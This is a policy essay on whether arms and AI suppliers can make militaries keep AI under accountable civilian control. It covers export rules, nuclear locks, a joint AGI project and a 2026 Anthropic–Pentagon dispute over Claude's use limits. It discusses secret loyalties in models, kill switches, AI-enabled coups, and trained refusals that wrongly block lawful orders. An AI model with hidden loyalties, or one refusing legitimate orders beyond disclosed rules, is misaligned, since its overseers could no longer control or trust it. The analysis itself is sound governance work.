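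The State Department vetted about 160,000 individuals and units in the 2012 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of the Leahy provisions. Congress set aside $20 million for human rights vetting in 2024. If the number of cases was still similar, that was about $125 per case, not counting other funding and embassy staff time. This might pay for a search of existing records, but not for an investigation of who really commands a unit.

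Nobody has clearly established how much the laws change foreign armies. Open Society Foundations' *The Law That Helps the U.S. Stop Heinous Crimes by Foreign Militaries* credits them with encouraging governments in Central and South America to crack down on abuses. That is plausible, but those governments also faced pressure from their own courts, voters and victims' families. CRSS's *The Leahy Law and Human Rights Accountability in Afghanistan* describes notorious commanders who kept receiving substantial American help after 2003. These cases are stronger evidence that the United States did not apply the law than that the law is ineffective when applied.

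Uneven enforcement weakens any incentive to reform. *Human Rights* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended better guidance, monitoring and training. Human Rights First notes that the US government discloses little about which units it has barred, which adds to suspicions that it treats close partners more leniently. DAWN, an advocacy group that focuses on the Middle East, argues that suspending part of a country's aid has had a negligible effect on abuses because much more aid kept flowing. A foreign government that expects aid to continue despite abuses has little reason to prosecute its own officers.

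The laws also have a large gap, because the executive branch applies them to aid but not to sales. An army that pays for its own weapons avoids the test, and one that bought its own AI would too.

Even perfect enforcement of the laws would not test civilian control, because a disciplined unit with a clean record could pass the vetting and then surround parliament. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that the laws bar training for abusive units, even though that training usually stresses obedience to civilians and these units presumably need it most. To support civilian control through similar vetting, a supplier would also have to examine the ministry and legislature above the unit.

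### The nuclear weapons that America kept locked

NATO's shared nuclear weapons are the strongest precedent for letting an outside state block an army from using its weapons. From the late 1950s, the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies' aircraft and missiles to carry in wartime. American personnel kept custody of the warheads because US law barred the government from handing them over. Some missiles also had dual-key controls. To launch a Thor missile in Britain, for example, a British and an American officer each had to turn a key.

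Custody looked much weaker on allied aircraft that stood ready to take off with American bombs attached. Members of Congress asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to a historical briefing that OpEdNews reposted. President John F. Kennedy also had doubts, according to the National Security Archive, and stopped sending more weapons until plans for electronic locks were under way. American officials wanted the locks, called permissive action links, to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" as well as an unauthorised launch by someone who had gone insane.

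A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The following March, his government gave Project PAL the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

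No ally is known to have seized or fired one of these weapons, or to have seriously tried, so no one can say how many seizures the locks prevented. The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 came closest to testing them. Tanker aircraft that refueled the plotters' jets took off from İncirlik air base, where outside experts believed the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs. The government later arrested the base's Turkish commander. The plotters apparently showed no interest in the bombs, and they would not have had the code if they had taken one.

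But keeping the bombs from the plotters did not stop the coup. American nuclear weapons likewise stayed in Greece, under American control, throughout the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974, when Greek civilians had no control of the army.

The arrangement was meant to serve the supplier, the United States, which wanted to prevent an unauthorised nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, and host governments got a kind of veto because they could refuse to turn their key or send their aircraft. But whoever ran the government held that veto, including officers who had seized power. Parliaments had no such veto, and several host governments have refused for decades even to confirm to their own parliaments that the weapons are there.

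A supplier could build a different lock for military AI, one that disabled the system unless the defence ministry and a legislative committee both renewed its authorisation every 30 days. The supplier would hold no key. However, someone who seized power the day after a renewal would have 29 days to consolidate it. An instant shutdown would avoid that delay, but it needs a live connection, which an enemy could jam or imitate. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but armies use AI every day, and a false alarm that disabled a country's logistics or air defences could be disastrous. Buyers would therefore accept such a lock much less readily than a code on a nuclear weapon.

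### Chips go to approved buyers, including monarchies

Chip suppliers have leverage mostly before delivery. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, and Forethought describes two of them, the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and the equipment maker ASML in the Netherlands, as currently irreplaceable. A few governments could therefore slow almost any country's effort to train the largest models. After delivery, though, a chip may work for years without the supplier's help, and its owner can switch it from hospital work to military targeting on the same day.

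The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop them from passing chips on to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided all countries into three groups. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

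Since then, the US government has relied more on individual deals and licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised large exports of chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided the companies met strict security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences to export certain powerful chips to China case by case. The conditions included independent testing in the United States, security procedures at the buyer and a ban on military use.

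These conditions concern where the chips go and what people use them for. The two Gulf states could both qualify, even though they are monarchies in which no elected legislature controls the army. This fits the rules' purpose of protecting American security and the American lead in AI. A buyer could also promise not to use the chips for military purposes and then train a general model that its army adopts later.

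Export rules sometimes respond to a coup. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the United States added the country to its list of those where exports to military users face special restrictions. But officials chose Myanmar individually, and the same list included China and Venezuela, where the army had not recently removed the government. The restrictions reflect American foreign policy rather than a general standard of civilian control.

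### A model can be cut off, unless the buyer has a copy

A supplier keeps more control over a model that runs on its own servers. It can see some of how the model is used, change it and end access within minutes, so an army that depends on remote access might be unable to use the model in a coup if the supplier acted quickly. However, an American company would also have to follow its government's orders. Companies can put similar limits in their own terms of use.

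A supplier can cut off a service quickly. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks. Ukraine's elected government was in charge of its army throughout. Buyers therefore have good reason to worry that the leverage that might stop a general could also force an elected government to change its policy.

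An army can reduce the risk of being cut off by running the model on computers it controls. The supplier then can't shut the model down unless it has built in a lock. It can still withhold updates, but an old model may be good enough for many military tasks. A ruler who had just taken power in a coup would probably care more about whether the system worked at the time than about missing later versions.

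Open-weight models give the supplier even less leverage. Their developers publish the file of numbers that makes the model work, so anyone with suitable computers can copy, modify and run it. In 2024, researchers linked to China's army described a military intelligence tool they had built from Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence at the time prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to take the file back. A country's own auditors can also examine an open-weight model more easily, which might help a legislature that has the staff for such audits.

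Competition limits the terms that any supplier can set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values the best AI system for its army at 100 and a rival supplier's system at 80. The best system comes with a condition that a parliamentary committee must be able to see its records, which lowers its value to the government to 70, so the government will buy the rival's system. If both suppliers set the same condition, and the best alternative without it is an open-weight model worth 60, the government will accept the condition and buy the best system. Once open-weight models are worth more than 70, the government will choose one of those instead, even if both suppliers keep the condition.

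Supplier states already coordinate some exports. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, but each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The members, which include Russia but not China, make decisions by consensus. A smaller group could agree faster. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and together the three countries controlled most of the relevant technology.

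Democratic allies may also want alternatives to American models. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French company Mistral AI. Having its own supplier makes France less exposed to American pressure, but it also gives other armies another place to buy models. Unless France and the United States agree on terms for civilian control, neither can expect the terms it sets alone to have much effect.

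### Has any supplier tested who commands the army?

None of the chip rules or Leahy provisions described above requires officials to judge whether accountable civilians control the buyer's army. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to consider whether weapons might contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, but it also has no test of civilian control. The US restriction on aid after coups comes closer, but it takes effect only after the government has fallen.

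A US law on aid to Pakistan shows that a supplier state can tie military aid to a test of civilian control. Under the Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act of 2009, the secretary of state had to certify that Pakistan's security forces were not substantially subverting its political or judicial processes before the country could receive certain military aid. The administration also had to report on civilian control, including how far civilian leaders and parliament oversaw the military budget, the chain of command, senior promotions and strategic planning. These are close to the areas that Kuehn and Croissant use to measure civilian control.

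Pakistan's generals objected publicly almost immediately, and many politicians called the conditions an insult to national sovereignty. The Obama administration certified in 2011 that Pakistan met the conditions, then waived them in 2012. The United States needed Pakistani routes to supply its war in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's army knew this. Conditions on civilian control may work elsewhere, but this case shows that they can achieve little when the supplier needs the army more than the army needs the aid.

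*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) starts from the finding that countries receiving more conditional military aid tend to cooperate less on security. Suppliers may spend most on the partners that are hardest to persuade, so the pattern doesn't show that aid reduces cooperation. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that more aid will buy more compliance.

Suppliers of military AI could copy the reporting requirements from the Pakistan case and also require that an auditor outside the chain of command have access to the system's logs and training data. They could make the first delivery conditional on these terms and check compliance before each major update. To avoid repeating what happened with Pakistan, they would also have to decide beforehand what they would withhold, because by the time a crisis comes they may depend on the army's help.

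### A jointly owned AI project

A group of democracies could instead own the most capable AI together, so that no single government decided who received it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. MacAskill and Hadshar think a similar organisation could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

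Intelsat gave countries votes according to how much they used the system. Under the first agreement, the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so with their support the United States could then overrule all the European members on those decisions. A new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

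Intelsat shows that a leading state can accept limits on a technology it could have developed alone. But the members' armies did not depend on Intelsat, and they built separate satellite systems for secret communications. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI will matter much more to armies, which could make the United States less willing to share it. Intelsat is better evidence that allies can run a commercial network together than that they can jointly control military technology.

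MacAskill set out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), although he describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, though companies would get no votes.

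Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to release a model and what limits to put on its behaviour, such as a ban on loyalty to one person or country. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so their votes would be enough only if all eight agreed.

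But some shares would carry no votes. The plan leaves open whether those shares still count towards the total, and is unclear on whether countries in good standing that have not joined can vote. The table shows the American share if only voting shares count.

| Who owns the 23 per cent on sale? | US share if countries in good standing vote | US share if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Other member countries own all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
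| Companies own all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the bottom row, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes and could take every major decision alone. This could happen on the project's first day, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. If votes were instead counted as a share of all equity, the United States would always need others' votes. How votes are counted could therefore determine whether the allies had any formal power over the model's loyalties.

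As a second safeguard, MacAskill's summary of the plan requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, however many shares it owned. But his draft treaty leaves this requirement out. Restoring it would constrain the United States more than a modest change in the number of shares would.

Even with that safeguard, the United States could block any major decision, because a two-thirds majority requires at least a large part of its 52 per cent of the votes. Enforcing the project's rules is a major decision, so the other members could not vote to enforce them against the United States.

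The plan therefore also includes technical locks. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's file and split it among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. This reverses the nuclear arrangement, because smaller allies would hold a lock on the leading state. But half the computing power would be on American territory, where the government could send soldiers to disconnect a kill switch. The locks would also do little once somebody copied an unlocked model to a computer outside the project.

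MacAskill hopes that a coalition would be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a single country, since each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Those checks would help protect members from one another and might give them some warning of a takeover within the leading state, but they would not put each member's army under its own parliament. Under the draft treaty, a country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission and has not attacked members. A junta could meet both conditions and receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models. The members could add accountable civilian control as a third condition, but the countries with the most capable military AI would be exempt unless the members also applied it to themselves.

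## Can AI companies hold a military to limits, and should they?

The states with the most capable military AI are also home to most of the companies that make it, so those companies might be able to restrain armies that no foreign supplier can. In 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tried to set such limits by refusing to let the US Defense Department use Claude for two purposes, and the department shut the company out of military work. Neither purpose was a coup, but the dispute is the best evidence so far of how well a company's limits can restrain a military.

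### What a company still controls after delivery

A company can limit an army's use of its model in four main ways. It can write restrictions into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, or stop providing the service. All four work best when the model runs on the company's own computers.

The military does much of its work on systems that the company cannot see. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The table compares Claude Gov with Anthropic's ordinary service and draws mainly on the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic.

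| Means | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Apply | Apply, but Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Also part of the model, though Anthropic can train this version differently |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful activity as it happens, and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
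| Withdrawal | Anthropic can end access | Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model it has delivered, but can decline to supply the next one |

Of the limits a company can set, only the contract and the model's training remain fully in place after the model is delivered. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it could not control Claude once the military had deployed it, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. A contract is a weak restraint if the company cannot detect a breach and nobody inside the military reports it.

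Trained refusals are stronger because they stay in the model wherever it runs. But the company has to choose them before it knows the circumstances in which they will apply. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it, so they could reject one that refused too much. An army that had the model's weights could probably train some refusals away, as researchers have done with open-weight models.

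### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic's terms had always included the two limits, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for them to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. With the two limits in force, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

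That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

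Anthropic and the department also quarrelled over an actual operation. An Anthropic executive had commented to a military software supplier about the use of Claude, and the department took the comment as questioning whether that use was proper. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The government did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

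Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

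Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even on unrelated work.

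The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. In a supporting memorandum, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called the company hostile and warned that it might disable the model during a war. The morning after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". By April, according to press reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency was beginning to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government apparently still wanted the technology, and it is hard to believe that officials seriously expected sabotage.

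### What a rival accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract barred their use to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control, and OpenAI said the agreement locked in those rules as they stood at signing. OpenAI would also run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems.

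In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed these measures as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion proves little. Anthropic's written limits were stricter, since they did not depend on the government's own rules. But a company that runs the model itself has a better chance of noticing a breach, so OpenAI may have kept more practical control than Anthropic had.

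When Anthropic refused, the department lost a supplier it valued but still had access to capable AI. One soldier's refusal can stop a plan that needs everyone, but an army can escape one company's limit if just one other company agrees to supply it without that limit. As an invented example, if four companies make good enough models and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on the same limit, the chance that all four insist is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 6 per cent.

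### Two courts, two laws

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that one of the two designations was unlawful. It was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and produced no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. The department could still choose another supplier.

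The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation requires no hostile motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, although RedState quotes him as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

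According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas also accepted the department's worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because of Anthropic's training. He relied partly on Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. Judge Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

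The two courts also described Anthropic's power over the model differently. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the limits on the department's use as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce them through training. Both could be right, because the limits on the current model may be only contractual while Anthropic trains the next one to enforce them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court relied on possible future updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. But any replacement would have to pass the department's own tests, which should make a hidden change harder.

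In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other dangers.

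On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though Judge Lin's order still blocks the broader ban.

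The ruling makes it riskier for a company to hold its own government to limits. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Some companies might give up a $200 million contract for a principle, but far fewer would also risk the rest of their business.

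### Could companies refuse together?

The Frontier Model Forum, the obvious place for companies to agree on common limits, does not set terms for military customers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members share safety research and information about dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology and cyber security.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The pledges concern the pace and safety of AI development and don't cover how armies use the results. They could still help detect secret loyalties, because an evaluator inside the company might see training data and internal tests that a foreign inspector never would. That depends on what access the companies grant and whether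 it includes models they build for the military.

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. None of the reported commitments limits what an army may do with AI. An auditor could perhaps check whether a company's executives had secret control of its models, but the accord would be a poor safeguard against misuse by a president, because Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it.

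Competition law makes it risky for companies to go further. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements between rivals not to deal with a customer. In 1983 lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would improve the defence of poor clients, but the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in 1990 (*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*).

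AI companies that jointly refused to sell for certain uses would not be asking for more money, so a court might weigh the benefits of their agreement instead of automatically ruling it illegal. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The companies would also risk a lawsuit from the government they had refused.

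AI companies have safer options. Each can publish its own limits and decide independently whether to match a rival's. They can also lobby together for a law, and American courts generally protect such lobbying. The Defense Production Act gives some legal protection to voluntary agreements among companies, but the executive branch must sponsor them, so a president could refuse to sponsor an agreement meant to restrain him.

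### Safeguards against a takeover

Even if every company had adopted Anthropic's two limits, they would not have ruled out a coup. Plotters could have used Claude to plan one, for instance, without any autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought designed their safeguards specifically for AI-enabled coups. They ask AI companies to:

- adopt rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and apply them to their own executives and to governments as well as ordinary customers;
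- audit their models for secret loyalties, and protect them against tampering;
- publish more about what the models can do and how the companies use them;
- share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

Governments would write these requirements into contracts and laws. They would also buy military AI from several suppliers, prohibit government AI from serving partisan interests, and ensure that no single person could direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

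A company could carry out the audits and some of the training before delivery, so those safeguards would remain in place on a system run by the army. The rule about how many systems one person can direct would not, because it depends on how the army organises its command, and the company may not know how many other systems the same general controls. Forethought is therefore right to give governments much of the work, although the safeguards may have to restrain the government itself.

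In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues develop one of the safeguards. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would loyally serve the person in charge but refuse to break the law for them. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison. A machine might have neither motive, so its developers would have to build in the refusal.

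This approach answers part of the government's complaint against Anthropic. A contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't cover unlawful ones, so a system that refused only illegal orders would be consistent with it. The company would be applying public law rather than its own morality. But the system could also refuse lawful orders by mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army gives 10,000 orders and ten are illegal. A cautious system that refuses 95 per cent of the illegal orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones will refuse about ten illegal orders and 100 lawful ones. No commander would tolerate that many wrongful refusals in a war. A system that refuses only clearly illegal orders might stop just six of the ten, but if it wrongly refuses one lawful order in 10,000, about six in seven of its refusals will be correct. American military law similarly lets soldiers presume that an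 order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, as an order to commit a crime would be. An attempt to seize power might involve patently illegal orders, but careful plotters would try to make their orders look legal.

### An order to seal off parliament

Imagine protesters have gathered outside a country's parliament. An emergency law lets the army protect public buildings from violence, and the president orders a fleet of AI-controlled drones to seal off the building. Parliament is due to vote that afternoon on removing him, and the opposition says the order's real purpose is to prevent the vote. At noon a court tells the army to withdraw, but the president's lawyers reply that the court has no jurisdiction and that he has appealed.

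The drones cannot just follow the law, because the people who normally interpret it disagree about what it says. Someone must have decided beforehand whose interpretation the drones will follow.

| Who interprets the law? | What the drones do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The president's lawyers | Seal off the building | The lawyers work for the person giving the order |
| The company, through training | Whatever its engineers thought the law required | The engineers did not foresee this case, and nobody elected them |
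| The AI, by predicting what a higher court would say | Depends on how violent it believes the protest to be | The army supplies most of its information and could deceive it |
| The court | Withdraw when they receive the ruling | A later ruling might come after the vote, and someone could block or forge the message |

Having an AI follow legal precedent would not necessarily help. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the US Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Courts have examined some later deployments more closely, but an AI that applied the old ruling literally would accept the president's description of a protest as an emergency.

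A narrower rule would require less interpretation. The legislature could pass a law banning military AI from ever stopping legislators from entering parliament or voting. The drones could guard parliament against the protesters while letting members through, without having to judge whether the emergency was real. If the president claimed that a bomb made it necessary to keep everyone out, the system could require confirmation from the speaker of parliament. This safeguard could fail if the speaker were captured or supported the president. But elected legislators would have chosen the rule in advance and in public, and neither the company nor the commander could change it alone.

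### A private veto or a useful refusal?

Whatever his motives, Hegseth had a serious objection to Anthropic's position. If a company could stop a weapon during an operation, its executives would hold some of the power that belongs to the elected government, and voters cannot remove them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over the lawful uses of a mission-critical system.

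A limit is least like a veto when the company discloses it before the sale and applies it to every operation. The government then knows what it is buying and can choose another supplier. Approving uses one at a time is much more like a veto. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic may have been trying to be flexible, but its offer would have given executives a say in particular operations. A limit with no exceptions would fit better with civilian control, even if it were less convenient for the military.

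Hidden limits are worse than either. Lawfare reports that the government feared undisclosed restrictions built on Anthropic's private moral views. Nobody has shown that Claude Gov contained any, but the concern is reasonable in principle. An army may be unable to tell a well-meant secret refusal from a secret loyalty until a crisis comes, and the company could use the same training methods to create both. Companies should therefore tell the buyer, and ideally a legislative committee, about every refusal they deliberately train into a military model.

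One argument for letting companies refuse is that refusing to help is different from taking command. An officer who resigns rather than carry out a policy leaves the decision with civilians, and so does a company that declines a contract. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies can be punished for refusing, the government can compel their help much as it commands soldiers, but without giving them a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders.

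A refusal can also bring to the legislature a question that the executive would have settled alone. Neither Congress nor the public had much reason to discuss the Pentagon's terms for AI before this dispute. "All lawful uses" is a fair standard if the law is up to date and somebody outside the executive can enforce it. Amodei complained that the law on surveillance had not kept up.

Still, companies are not a dependable safeguard for accountable civilian control. They can abandon a limit when they need money or fear the government, and Forethought considers company executives the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI systems. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons largely by saying that Claude was unreliable, and that argument will weaken as models improve.

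Legislatures could take over much of this role. If Congress banned the uses Anthropic objected to, a company that trained its models to refuse them would be enforcing a public decision. Congress could also state that a disclosed refusal to carry out clearly illegal orders does not make a supplier a security risk. The appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" appears to leave that question open.

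## What happens when the threat comes from an elected leader or a leading state?

A legislature can limit military AI only while it can still make the executive obey. An elected leader who wants to escape those limits may start by using the powers of the office to weaken the legislature and the courts. Rules against coups are a poor defence against this, because the army is still obeying the lawful head of government.

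### Soldiers who obey the president

On 25 July 2021 Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. An army vehicle blocked parliament's gates, and soldiers turned the speaker away. Saied then ruled by decree. The African Union never suspended Tunisia, yet it suspended Guinea that September, five days after officers seized power there.

In Guinea, outsiders only had to see that soldiers had removed the government, but in Tunisia they would have had to judge whether the constitution's emergency powers allowed what Saied did. Tunisia had never set up the constitutional court that would have decided that question.

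South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, failed at something similar. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, enough members had got inside to vote against the decree, 190 to none. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the next April, it said parliament had been able to vote partly because citizens resisted and soldiers carried out their orders passively. No international organisation could have acted that quickly. Machines carrying out the same orders at full speed might have left parliament no time to vote.

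Most takeovers are gradual, and outsiders may never find a moment to respond. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) argue that membership of international bodies gives aspiring autocrats political cover, because other governments expect it to make a country more democratic eventually and so hesitate to punish breaches that look minor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders respond only when a country loses 10 points at once on a 100-point democracy scale. A leader could then lower the score by 48 points in six steps of 8 without provoking a response, and without taking the single large gamble in the deterrence model.

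### Do international organisations strengthen executives?

Membership might even help such a leader. Meyerrose (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, argues that international organisations can make backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions by elected officials, more likely in new democracies. These organisations concentrate on elections and leaders and neglect parties, legislatures and courts. They deal mainly with the executive, which gains power at home as a result. They also settle policies that parties would otherwise argue about, so parties and legislatures have less chance to develop.

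In *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, a draft of her later book, Meyerrose tests a version of this argument on 81 countries that were at least minimally democratic in 1996. She counts each country's memberships in powerful organisations, drawn from a set of 76, and compares them with the change in its liberal democracy score over the next five years. She separates organisations whose members take binding decisions together ("pooling") from those whose own institutions can decide independently ("delegation"), and also counts organisations that cover many policy areas.

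In new democracies, more memberships of each kind were associated with a later decline. When she added 19 long-established democracies, only the result for pooling remained significant at the 95 per cent level. Pooling was also associated with weaker checks on the executive on all five of her measures, including whether the legislature investigates it. Backsliding had no significant relationship with membership of weak organisations or of those that handle technical subjects such as health and transport, but it did with membership of those that handle military cooperation.

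The size of the effect is hard to believe. Meyerrose interprets her coefficients to mean that each extra membership lowers a country's score by between 0.06 and 0.37 over five years. The largest five-year fall anywhere in her data is 0.35, so the upper estimate for a single membership is larger than any fall a country actually had. The direction of the result may be right, but these numbers cannot be used to predict what joining an organisation would do.

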